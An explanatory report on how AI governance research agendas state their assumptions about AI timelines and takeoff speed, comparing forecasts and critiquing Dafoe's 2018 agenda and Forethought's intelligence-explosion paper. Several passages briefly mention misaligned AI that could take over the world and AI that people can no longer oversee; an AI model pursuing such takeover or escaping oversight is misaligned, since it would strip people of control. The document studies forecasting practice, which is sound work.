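# Stating Timeline and Takeoff Assumptions in AI Governance Research Agendas

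## Timelines, takeoff and why a research agenda depends on them

AI governance covers the laws, institutions, company practices and international agreements that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence, and the research behind them. Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018) defines the field as the study of how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI systems, meaning systems substantially more capable, and more dangerous, than those of 2018. AI safety, the sister field of AI governance, deals with the technical question of how to build such systems.

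A research agenda sets out which questions a group or a whole field should study, and usually why. Dafoe's agenda sorts its questions into three clusters: the technical landscape, the politics of AI, and the institutions people would ideally create. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, he called it a "research landscape document", and in its preface he told readers not to expect strong advice about what to prioritise. Other agendas do give that advice, and funders and young researchers act on it.

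Most of these questions concern AI systems that nobody has built yet. An author who ranks the questions must therefore make assumptions about when those systems will arrive and how fast AI will advance afterwards. In this report, a premise is an assumption about the future on which the choice or value of research depends.

A fairly small set of organisations produces much of this work. GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, began as Dafoe's group at the University of Oxford and is now an independent non-profit. Forethought is a small research group that studies how society could handle very rapid AI progress. RAND is a large American research institution that has advised the US government, especially its armed forces, since the 1940s. IAPS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is a think tank that works on policy for advanced AI, with an emphasis on security. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence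 Research Institute, has a technical governance team. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), by two members of that team, bases its agenda on the belief that the default course of AI development is highly likely to lead to catastrophe.

### Milestones, timelines and takeoff

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a milestone, meaning a particular level of capability or impact. Takeoff is the period of AI progress after a milestone, and people describe it by how fast AI's capabilities or effects on the world grow.

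The choice of milestone can change a forecast by decades. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, summarises a December 2024 survey by the research group AI Impacts of people who publish at leading AI venues. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. They gave the same chance that it would be possible to automate every occupation by 2098. The two questions sound similar, and AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year gap between the answers.

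The term "transformative AI" has the same problem. The Center for the Governance of AI's *About us* page from its Oxford years used it for systems whose long-term impacts may be as profound as those of the industrial revolution. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, uses it for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend) and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Because these definitions differ, a date forecast under one does not apply to the other.

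Nobody knows the year in advance, so a careful forecaster spreads probability over many years. Here is an invented example, for the milestone at which AI can do all the work of AI research:

| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 15% | 25% |
| 2029 | 10% | 35% |
| 2030 | 10% | 45% |
| 2031 | 10% | 55% |
| 2032 | 5% | 60% |
| 2033–2040 | 20% | 80% |
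| 2041–2060 | 10% | 90% |
| After 2060, or never | 10% | 100% |

The mode is the most likely year, here 2028. The median is the year in which the cumulative probability passes one half, here 2031. The 80% interval leaves out the earliest tenth and the latest tenth of the probability, and here runs from 2028 to 2060. All three accurately summarize the same belief, but they give very different impressions. Someone who hears only "most likely 2028" won't know that this forecaster sees just a 25% chance of arrival by the end of that year.

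Real forecasts have this lopsided shape too. Ord's example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Kokotajlo was forecasting when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His distribution at the time peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord objects to single numbers because people told "4 years" will hear something like "between 3 and 5 years". Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

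People who agree on timelines can still disagree about takeoff. Some researchers expect that if AI automated AI research, the resulting acceleration would be large enough to transform the economy, while others doubt it. Because of this disagreement, METR (2025), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a pilot survey of 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters (people with strong records at predicting world events).

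Even a single forecaster's estimates can span a wide range. In the AI Futures Project update of 16 August 2026, Brendan Halstead estimated how long AI would take to get from the Automated Coder to matching top experts at nearly everything. The Automated Coder is the point at which a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Halstead gave equal weight to capping the time between the two milestones at two years, five years, ten years or not at all. In a quarter of his simulated runs, he also set a minimum of six months, in case real research has bottlenecks that his model omits.

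### From premise to priority

*Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review of the field, calls such features of the world strategic parameters and lists timelines among them. It says that they determine which interventions are appropriate, necessary or viable. Two invented proposals show how this works.

In the emergency plan, a government spends six months preparing for the possibility of learning that a company has automated its AI research. The government decides which official would take charge, what legal power would let inspectors into a data centre, and whom to contact in other governments. In the staffing proposal, a regulator recruits and trains a hundred engineers over six years, starting in January 2027, until it can examine the most capable AI models without the companies' help.

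Timeline and takeoff assumptions affect which problems a research agenda needs to address. The emergency plan addresses a real problem only if AI research can be automated while the plan is still current and progress afterwards is fast enough to cause an emergency. Dafoe opened his agenda with such a scenario, in which a leading lab concludes that a big push would give it superhuman capabilities in strategic domains within 6 to 24 months. That scenario raises questions such as which capabilities will come first and which plans for deploying them would turn out well. If AI instead spreads through the economy over decades, those questions lose their urgency. Others on Dafoe's list, such as inequality and the displacement of workers, would still be pressing, and the regulator's engineers would still have plenty of work.

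Timelines also determine how many years a proposal has to take effect. The engineers reach full strength in January 2033. On the invented distribution above, there is a 40% chance that automated AI research arrives after that date. If it arrives in 2027, the regulator will have little more than its first year's intake. Much of what researchers and funders might do also takes years to have its full effect. Ord's examples include founding a field, completing a PhD and rising through a government department, and he estimates that a book takes about five years to have real impact. He thinks people who work on transformative AI probably underrate projects that need five years or more, though he grants that the field's present neglect is a reason to favour direct work now.

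The arrival date also affects which companies and governments will matter. If transformative AI comes in 2028, Ord expects the US president, the major firms and the main technologies to be roughly the same as today. By 2035, a burst bubble may have bankrupted the leading companies, and American export controls may have backfired by giving China 13 years to build its own chip industry. Unemployment may have reached double figures and changed what voters will accept. Many details of an emergency plan written in 2027, including the names of firms and officials, would be out of date by then, but engineers who know how to test models would still be useful, whoever built the models. Ord therefore advises anyone who takes late arrival seriously to be less excited about approaches tailored to present circumstances.

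If AI will soon do research well and cheaply, people can leave to later systems any question whose answer nobody needs before then. The regulator's long-term legal charter might be able to wait. The emergency plan cannot, because it is needed at the moment such systems appear. The same reasoning casts some doubt on the staffing proposal, even when there is time to complete it, because AI able to examine other AI might make a hundred human engineers the wrong investment. But deferral works only if takeoff leaves time between the arrival of AI that can help and the arrival of AI that people can no longer oversee, and only if people can trust the help. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's forecast of 10 November, that companies are not on track to align an AI that can replace their researchers. If they are right, leaving the hard questions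 to that AI would not save work.

Takeoff speed can reverse a conclusion drawn from the timeline alone. If AI automates its own research in 2027 but systems that dominate human experts take another eight years, the engineers would arrive with about two years to spare. The emergency plan would gain the government little, because officials would have time to work out a response as they went. The case for the emergency plan therefore depends on both short timelines and a fast takeoff.

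One response is to refuse to choose. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, rejects any plan that needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, and any plan that assumes 2027 and has no fallback if events take longer. This is sound advice for a government, which can pursue plans for both cases, but it helps less with a single grant or career.

### How far forecasts differed in late 2026

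On 5 November 2026 METR released the report that shifted the most recent round of forecasts. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI models.

Lifland and colleagues took this to imply that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Under their most aggressive model, less than three months old, the chance of this had been below 4%. All of them now forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely solely on automated researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put even odds on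 it arriving before 2029. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had already moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April.

These forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, a condition the group stated only in August, after admitting it had been unclear on the point. The condition matters for governance research because many agendas look for ways to slow or steer AI development, and the forecasts describe what happens if none of those efforts succeed.

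Other forecasters gave later dates. Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below one half, though not far below. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, the average forecast of the time left until artificial general intelligence (AGI) fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years, according to Ord's essay for Forethought. The pooled estimate is still very broad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* surveyed a panel between 20 April and 11 May, and the median expert gave 2050 for AGI, on condition that it arrives before 2100. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean comparison of forecasts, reports that the panel defined AGI as AI that outperforms a top-10% professional at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times the human cost.

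Different definitions explain only part of this spread. The panel's AGI is fairly close to the AI Futures Project's white-collar milestone, but the dates are still about two decades apart. The panel also answered six months before METR's report, which accounts for some of the rest. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. That is a reason to distrust late dates, but misses over 18 months are weak evidence about a forecast that runs to 2050.

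There are also reasons to distrust the early dates. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report, as Mother Jones noted, so outsiders cannot check how strong it is. Lifland and colleagues published in haste and warned of possible modelling errors, though they thought these very unlikely to overturn their main conclusions. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam cites internal data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the popular extrapolations predict.

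The AI Futures Project forecasts that AI research will stop needing people at least five years before the last of the regulator's hundred engineers finishes training. Under the expert panel's median forecast, however, the engineers would work in their posts for 17 years before AGI arrives.

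## What a usable statement of a premise contains

Suppose the proposal for the emergency plan states its premise as "Transformative AI may arrive soon, and takeoff could be fast." Almost nobody could disagree, because "may" could mean a 2% chance or an 80% chance, and "soon" could mean two years or twenty. A funder who expects AGI next year and one who expects it in 2050 could both accept the sentence, and neither would learn from it whether the plan deserves money.

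A usable statement names the milestone and gives probabilities for a range of dates. It identifies the forecaster, the date of the forecast and the conditions attached to it. It gives the speed of takeoff in measurable units. It also states how confident the author is and which conclusions would change if the premise were false.

### The milestone

Vague milestones can still be useful. In his essay for Forethought, Ord compares AGI to a cloud that hikers see on a mountain far above them. The cloud has no sharp edge, but the hikers are still wise to rope themselves together before they enter it. The vagueness becomes a problem only at the boundary, where they can't agree whether they are inside yet. Ord thinks forecasters are getting close to that boundary, since a February 2026 piece in *Nature* argued that existing AI already counts as AGI. On that reading, an agenda that rests on "AGI by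 2030" has a premise that was already met when the agenda was funded.

A definition helps if two people could use it to check whether the milestone has arrived. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AGI, defines "Exceptional AGI" as a system that at least matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. It defines "short timelines" as the arrival of such a system before the end of the decade. People could still disagree about what counts as a wide range of tasks, but that disagreement is much narrower than one about the meaning of "soon".

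The milestone also has to suit the work. Ord wanted the date after which most plans would be disrupted. AI able to take over the world would do that, but so would AI that had made half of all people permanently unemployable, and the two could arrive years apart. In an interview summarised in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord compared a new superintelligence to an exceptionally bright graduate, who has more potential than anyone in the office but no experience of the job. He estimated that such a system would take from six months to 20 years to be able to do senior work, depending on the job. An agenda on unemployment that borrows a forecast of superintelligence could therefore be two decades early.

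One common mistake Ord lists in the same interview is forecasting what AI "could" do when the question is what it "will" do. A regulator that tests models for dangerous abilities needs to know when AI could have them, while a labour ministry needs to know when employers will use AI.

### The spread of probability

Ord argues against naming a single year, first because well-informed people disagree. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in early 2025 that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly arrive by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Ord argues that anyone who settles on a narrow range of years must think it very unlikely that the well-informed people who disagree see things more clearly. This argument is weaker against someone with evidence that the others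 lack, such as a researcher inside an AI company. But Ord also points out that the forecasters themselves are uncertain, and this point doesn't depend on deferring to others.

His main example is Kokotajlo's lopsided distribution, with its peak in 2028 and its long tail. Ord divided it up by American presidential terms:

| When AI matches top experts at nearly everything | Probability |
|---|---|
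| The current presidential term | 28% |
| The next term | 35% |
| The term after that | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would be preparing for an outcome with a 35% chance. The plan would not address the 28% chance of an earlier arrival, and it would miss any opportunities a slower decade offered.

Stating a timeline as a single year can also make people seem to disagree when they don't. People who worry about AI tend to say that it could transform the world within a few years, and more conservative people tend to reply that 10 to 20 years is more likely. Ord notes that both statements are true under his own probability distribution.

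A broad range of timelines creates its own problem, because a government minister told that AI might arrive in three years or in a hundred may simply pick the date that suits existing policy. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts also find it credible that there will be no eruption.

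An author can make a premise more precise by giving the probability that transformative AI will arrive before the work has an effect. Ord puts the chance of arrival within five years, roughly the time a book needs to have an effect, at about 1 in 5, so a book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. A funder can use that figure directly, but could not have calculated it from Ord's 80% interval for arrival, 3 to 100 years, alone.

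### How "AI 2027" became a prediction

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the near future in which an AI company recklessly lets its systems improve themselves. Many people took the title as a forecast. Ord reports that many media outlets presented the story as a sharp prediction, although the AI Futures Project had intended it as an illustrative scenario.

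The year 2027 was once close to a forecast. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in January 2026, reports that Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when work on the scenario's first draft began in January 2024. By the time *AI 2027* was published, his median had moved to 2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. The group writes that it was never confident AGI would arrive in 2027 and that it emphasised its uncertainty several times in the scenario.

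The trouble grew when the group released a new forecasting model at the end of 2025. *The Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and *Inc* wrote that the expert had predicted the end of humanity in 2027 and was now changing his mind. The group objected that several outlets had compared its old mode with a new median. Kokotajlo's median in January 2026 was December 2030, which is about three and a half years later than the old mode of mid-2027 but about two and a half years later than his own earlier median of mid-2028.

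The group accepted part of the blame, admitting that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently, and added a paragraph about its uncertainty to the scenario's foreword. Lifland defended the format in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), saying that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working events out in detail and offering specific hypotheses is valuable even when any particular one is unlikely.

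That is a good reason to write a scenario, but it doesn't help someone who has seen only the title. The text disclosed the authors' uncertainty, but much of the press missed it. An agenda built around a scenario should therefore give the scenario's probability beside its date, so that anyone quoting one sees the other.

### Whose forecast, from when, and on what condition

The same episode shows why a forecast should be attributed to a named person. The new model's website displayed dates based on Lifland's estimates by default, as a note on the page explained, but four newspapers reported those dates as Kokotajlo's. The two men's medians for AI that matches top experts were about four years apart, at December 2030 and January 2035. The AI Futures Project has since changed the default to Kokotajlo's estimates.

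A model's output can also differ from the beliefs of the person who built it. In January 2026 Lifland expected the Automated Coder to arrive about 1.5 years later than his model predicted. He expected AI that matches top experts about 1.5 years earlier than the model predicted, because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. The gap between his two dates was therefore about three years shorter than the gap between the model's. An agenda that cites only "the AI Futures model" implies a much slower takeoff than Lifland expected.

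Forecasts also go out of date. The group's record of Kokotajlo's medians for AGI runs from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2050 in early 2020, 2030 that November, 2027 by the end of 2022, and back to 2030 in November 2025. The second 2030 forecast left five years to prepare instead of ten. The milestone had changed too, since in 2020 he was forecasting a "point of no return". Without a date and a definition, "Kokotajlo's median is 2030" could refer to either forecast. Even giving the year a forecast was made may not be precise enough now, since the AI Futures Project plans to revise its numbers about every quarter.

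The probability a reader needs depends on whether they want to assume the forecast's conditions. Suppose a forecaster assumes no deliberate slowdown, as the AI Futures Project does, and gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. The forecaster also sees a 30% chance that governments will agree on a slowdown, which would cut the figure to 10%. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10%, or 38%. A researcher studying what happens without an agreement should use the 50%, and an official planning for either outcome should use the 38%. If the author gives only one number without saying which it is, one of these readers will probably use the wrong one.

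### The speed of takeoff

Takeoff has no standard unit. One option is the time between two milestones. Shah and colleagues cite a model by Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies AI and economic growth, which gives a median of three years between AI that can automate 20% of human cognitive work and AI that can automate nearly all of it. Officials can easily compare that figure with the time it takes to pass a law. But it depends heavily on the starting point. Forecasters who start at the Automated Coder measure a different period, so their "three years" would not mean the same thing. The figure also doesn't show how progress is spread over the period, and nearly all of it might come in the last six months.

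Another option is to describe how fast research effort grows as AI takes over the research. Shah and colleagues set out a standard economic model of this. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and I the amount of research effort. Then:

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ ÷ A^β

Here θ is a constant, λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and β measures how much harder new improvements become to find as software gets better. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computing hardware, better software means proportionally more research effort, so I = c × A, where c is the amount of hardware. Substituting this gives:

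growth rate of A = θ × c^λ × A^(λ − β)

The outcome now depends on whether λ is larger than β. If the ratio r = λ ÷ β is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster, and the model produces what Davidson calls a software-only singularity. For example, with β = 1 and λ = 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 13% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the model gives an infinite number of doublings in less than four years, though physical limits would stop the process well before then. With λ = 0.83 and β still 1, each doubling takes about 12% longer than the last, so progress slows.

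The second value comes from Erdil and colleagues, who estimated r for computer chess, the area with the best records, at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so 1 is only a little over one standard error away. Their median estimates for other kinds of software were above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether software progress would speed up or slow down. The model also overestimates growth by ignoring the computing power that researchers need for experiments, and underestimates it by assuming that no new hardware arrives. An author who writes "fast takeoff" in this sense should give a probability that r is above 1 and say how the need for experiments affects that probability.

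Economic growth is the most familiar measure. One model that Shah and colleagues cite allows world output to grow by more than 30% a year in 2045, while the economist William Nordhaus concluded that even 20% annual growth is a century or more away. Governments already collect output data, so anyone could check such a forecast, but the data might show a takeoff very late. If Ord is right that a brilliant system could need years to become competent at senior jobs, AI companies could go through a very fast takeoff while national output barely changed. People watching output would conclude that the premise had failed just when the emergency plan was needed.

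The word "continuous" causes similar confusion. Shah and colleagues assume that AI capabilities will grow without large jumps relative to the computing power, data and research effort that go into them. They explicitly do not assume that progress will be gradual over time, because automated research could make those inputs grow very quickly. An official who is reassured by the phrase "approximately continuous" has therefore misunderstood the assumption.

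The right measure depends on the agenda. The emergency plan needs the time between milestones, because that is how long officials would have to act. A study of tax revenue needs a measure of economic growth. A good statement can also combine several parts in one sentence. In surveys that Shah and colleagues cite, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely it was that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. That question specifies the starting point, the period and the speed. In each survey since 2016, most respondents have put the chance at about even or higher.

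### The author's confidence and what depends on it

In *Reasoning Transparency*, a 2017 guide published by the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser asks writers to help readers answer the question "How should I update my views in response to this?" His three main recommendations are to open with a summary that links to the supporting sections, indicate which considerations matter most to the conclusions, and say how confident the author is in each major claim and what supports it.

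Muehlhauser takes one of his examples from Open Philanthropy's own timeline premise, which gave transformative AI a chance of "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness" within 20 years. This means Open Philanthropy could imagine new evidence pushing its estimate below 10%, but would be very surprised to end up below 1%. Muehlhauser explains that the organisation used probabilities because this was a key premise in its case for prioritising AI risk, and he warns elsewhere in his guide that readers interpret words like "plausible" differently.

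Muehlhauser also wants authors to describe the kind of support they have, which might be a detailed analysis, a quick skim of some studies or a vague impression from conversations. In a report on consciousness, he warned readers not to treat his four main assumptions as findings, because he had held them before he began. The same warning would be useful in governance agendas. If five agendas all assume AGI around 2030 because their authors read the same forecast, a funder could easily mistake that one forecast for five independent pieces of evidence.

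Meeting his standards need not take much time. He describes a charity review with 125 endnotes as an extreme case that probably takes more effort than it is worth for most analysts. Often a phrase such as "I haven't checked" is enough.

Google DeepMind's plan is stronger on consequences. Allan Dafoe, who wrote the 2018 governance agenda, is one of its co-authors, though the plan deals with technical safety and leaves governance aside. Shah and colleagues list five assumptions, and attach evidence and implications to each:

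| Assumption | Some of the evidence | Effect on the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will keep building AI in broadly the current way | The computing power used for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and no mature alternative exists | Work on judging AI's actions accurately, because training depends on those judgements |
| AI will not stop improving at human level | AI already beats people at chess, Go and predicting protein structures | Use AI to help supervise AI |
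| Timelines are uncertain, and powerful AI by 2030 is plausible | Published forecasts vary widely, and AI forecasters have a poor record | Favour safety measures that developers could apply to current systems at short notice |
| AI may accelerate its own development | Some economic models allow it, and estimates of r do not rule it out | Use AI to speed up safety research too |
| Capabilities will not jump far ahead of the resources put in | Large jumps are rare in the history of technology, and scores on broad tests are fairly predictable | Test and revise the methods as AI improves, and leave risks from much more capable systems for later |

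Shah and colleagues also describe two ways their assumption that developers will keep building AI in the current way could prove wrong. If progress within the current approach stalls, much of their research becomes less relevant, but so does the danger it addresses, and they say the plan would "fail relatively gracefully". If a new approach replaces the current one, they would need to reconsider the plan fundamentally. Their assumption about jumps is testable too. It allows for surprises that are small, rare and limited to a narrow skill, so one sudden leap across many skills would count against it.

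The weak point in Shah and colleagues' premise is that they call powerful AI by 2030 "plausible" without giving a probability. This hardly matters for their main conclusion, because a company should have safety measures ready at short notice whether the chance is 10% or 50%. It matters more for foundational research, which they leave out of scope because it could take many years to produce results. A funder dividing money between that research and quicker methods would want to know which of the two figures they had in mind.

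### One vague premise, rewritten

The emergency plan's original premise was "Transformative AI may arrive soon, and takeoff could be fast." With invented numbers, which follow the earlier invented distribution where they can, a complete version might read:

> Writing on 1 December 2026, the plan's author gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do all the work of AI research by the end of 2028, a 45% chance by the end of 2030, and a 10% chance that this happens after 2060 or never. These figures assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, and the author is 80% confident that nobody will before the end of 2030. If AI reaches this milestone, the author gives a 40% chance that AI better than top human experts at nearly all cognitive work follows within a year, even if economic growth barely changes in that time. The dates come from published forecasts that the author has read but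 not checked. The 40% is a guess that a month of study could halve. The plan is worth its cost if the chance of a takeoff this fast, starting by the end of 2030, is above 5%. The list of contacts in other governments would be useful even without such a takeoff.

If a deliberate slowdown would rule out a fast takeoff by 2030, the chance that the plan is needed is 80% × 45% × 40%, or about 14%. Halving the takeoff estimate, which the author is least sure how to settle, leaves about 7%, so the plan is still worth funding. A funder who disagrees only about the dates, and gives the milestone a 10% chance by the end of 2030, gets about 3%. That funder should turn the plan down and perhaps pay for the list of contacts.

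## Agendas that state their premises: GovAI in 2018 and Forethought in 2025

Two published agendas state premises like those in the invented emergency plan. In 2018 Dafoe took a timeline from a survey of AI researchers and left the speed of takeoff open. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought went further and argued, step by step, that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress within a decade.

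### Dafoe's borrowed timeline

Dafoe stated his timeline in one sentence of his introduction. He wrote that AI experts saw about a 10% chance of AI capabilities emerging within a decade that could radically transform welfare, wealth or power, and about a 25% chance within two decades. He compared the possible scale of the change to that of the nuclear revolution or even the industrial revolution.

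A footnote cites a 2016 survey by Katja Grace, Dafoe and others as the source of the percentages. According to the footnote, the respondents had estimated a different milestone, when AI would be better than all humans at all tasks.

AI could reach the easier of these milestones decades before the harder one. An AI system that could break into almost any computer network might transform the balance of power while still being unable to do plumbing. Dafoe thought that many kinds of transformative AI might arrive long before AI had common sense, and gave cybersecurity, surveillance and persuasion as examples. AI that beats everyone at everything would certainly reach the milestone in his main text, so anyone who assigns a 25% probability to the harder milestone must assign at least 25% to the easier one, and probably a good deal more.

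The mismatch makes the agenda look more speculative than it is. Suppose a funder thinks AI has a 5% chance of beating all humans at all tasks by 2038, and a 50% chance of radically changing the balance of power by then. After reading the footnote, the funder would judge the agenda by the 5% figure, even though most of its questions, on surveillance, war and inequality, require only the second outcome.

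The dates don't quite match either. The respondents answered in 2016, so their ten years ended in 2026, while a reader of the 2018 agenda would take "the next decade" to end in 2028. Dafoe also claims in the introduction that this century AI is likely to become superhuman at most important tasks and, if nothing interrupts its development, to bring a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He then defines transformative AI more broadly, as AI that could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth or power. He gives numbers only for the survey's milestone, which the rest of the agenda hardly uses.

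His own appendix lists requirements for a good forecasting target, and one of them would have caught this. It says that nobody judging the outcome later should need to ask what the forecaster meant. "Better than all humans at all tasks" comes fairly close to meeting that requirement. "Could radically transform" does not, because people could argue for years about whether a given system had that potential.

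Dafoe warned that the survey's forecasts were not especially reliable, because nobody had shown that the respondents' probabilities matched how often the predicted events happened, and because the respondents were experts neither in forecasting nor in the large-scale development of AI. He added, as an informal judgment, that the median of other, more careful approaches gave a similar timeline. Those approaches probably support his figures better than the survey does, but he didn't name them, so readers can't check them.

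### Sudden progress and the work it would waste

Dafoe described two ways takeoff might happen but gave no probabilities. Transformative effects might arise gradually over the coming decades, which would make them easier to anticipate and govern. They might also come suddenly, perhaps because AI began to improve itself or because a breakthrough let developers make use of existing computing power.

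He explained the second possibility with a formula. Suppose progress equals the smallest of three inputs, such as computing power, data and ideas. If computing power and data both stand at 10 and ideas stand at 1, progress is 1. A single discovery that raises ideas to 10 then immediately multiplies progress by ten, with no change in the other two inputs. He listed Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and MIRI among those who had argued for rapid, general progress, and Robin Hanson, Paul Christiano and Katja Grace among those who had argued against it, at least if it were concentrated in one place. He noted that AI had so far advanced gradually and unevenly, which favours the sceptics, but he didn't choose a side.

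He did tell readers what depends on the answer. If AI improves suddenly across a broad range of tasks, he wrote, much of the proposed work "on sequences and kinds of AI" would be unproductive, because most transformative capabilities would arrive at the same time. He therefore put the question at the start of the agenda. The warning applies to questions such as whether AI that gives wise advice will arrive before AI that enables a decisive cyberattack. It doesn't apply to two of the agenda's three clusters, the politics of AI and the design of ideal institutions.

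Sudden progress would probably do more damage than Dafoe indicated. He conjectured that countries would cooperate more readily on international agreements if a cheat needed a long time to gain a decisive advantage, and if everyone could predict that the next generation of AI would not be transformative. Sudden progress would remove both conditions. Research on treaties would still matter, perhaps more than before, but researchers would have to look for agreements that inspectors could verify within weeks.

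Dafoe reported his timeline without arguing for it, so a reader who disagrees can do little except substitute another one. Readers of MacAskill and Moorhouse can disagree with a particular step in the argument.

### How fast AI research effort grows

MacAskill and Moorhouse start from AI research effort, their term for all the thinking that AI systems contribute to research. They measure it by the number of remote human researchers who would be needed to contribute as much.

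They estimate its growth by combining several trends. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year. Together these trends increase what they call effective training compute more than tenfold a year. AI of a given ability also becomes cheaper to run. Processing a million tokens (words or pieces of words) with GPT-3.5 cost $20 in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04, which they put at a roughly tenfold fall per year. The computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year. If developers used all these gains to run more copies of equally capable AI, the number of copies would grow 10 × 2.5 = 25-fold a year.

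Human research effort grows by about 4% a year at most. A 25-fold rise in AI research effort is an increase of 2,400%, and dividing 2,400 by 4 gives the claim that AI research effort is growing 600 times faster than human effort. This ratio does not measure the size of either, and a very small quantity can grow 600 times faster than a large one for several years and still contribute almost nothing.

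The estimate's weakest assumption is that doubling effective training compute halves the cost of running AI of a given ability. In a footnote, the June 2025 version of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that a study of a simple board game found a relationship close to this. For language models, it derives a less favourable relationship, in which halving the running cost takes four times as much effective training compute. In that case, a tenfold increase in effective training compute cuts running costs only about 3.2-fold, and AI research effort grows about 8-fold a year instead of 25-fold. The fall in prices supports the higher figure, though companies also set prices for commercial reasons.

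The estimate may also be too low. Developers can use extra computing power to run more capable AI instead of more copies, and a few brilliant researchers often achieve more than many average ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse leave out the gains from improving a model after its main training, which Anthropic informally put at a further threefold a year.

### When AI matches human researchers

Growth in AI effort starts to matter at what MacAskill and Moorhouse call parity, a word they use in more than one sense. A footnote to the June 2025 version defines parity as the point at which AI contributes as much as doubling the number of human researchers would. In the main text, it means that AI systems can collectively do almost all the thinking that research requires. AI could meet the footnote's definition by being extremely useful for half the tasks in a laboratory, but human researchers would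 still have to do the other half, so further growth in AI effort would soon stop helping much. The argument about what happens after parity therefore needs the main text's stricter definition.

They consider parity likely within two decades. Their evidence is that AI has improved very quickly on tests of research skills. GPT-4 did little better than guessing on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions, and 18 months later the best models outscored experts. On RE-Bench, a set of machine learning problems, AI matched specialists when both had about four hours. The length of machine learning tasks that AI could generally complete was doubling roughly every seven months, and a simple extrapolation suggested that AI would handle many month-long tasks within three to six years. In January 2026 METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, which strengthens that part of the evidence.

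A sceptic can reply that doing well on tests is not the same as doing research, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede much of this. They write that RE-Bench problems are self-contained and give quick feedback, while real researchers must choose what to work on and often wait days for an experiment to finish. They answer that companies have huge incentives to close the gap. Naam's figures from OpenAI suggest that incentives don't close it quickly, since the length of real tasks that AI completed there grew slowly between June and October. METR's November finding that AI development at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed points the other way, but it concerns AI research, which needs no laboratories or patients, while parity as the paper defines it covers all of science.

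The two versions also give different timelines. The June 2025 version says that AI is fairly likely to match the best human researchers "within the coming years". By August 2026 the website said "within the coming decade or two". It also warned, as the June version did not, that larger training runs might soon bring much smaller improvements. The website was still dated 11 March 2025, so readers could not tell from it how recent the forecast was.

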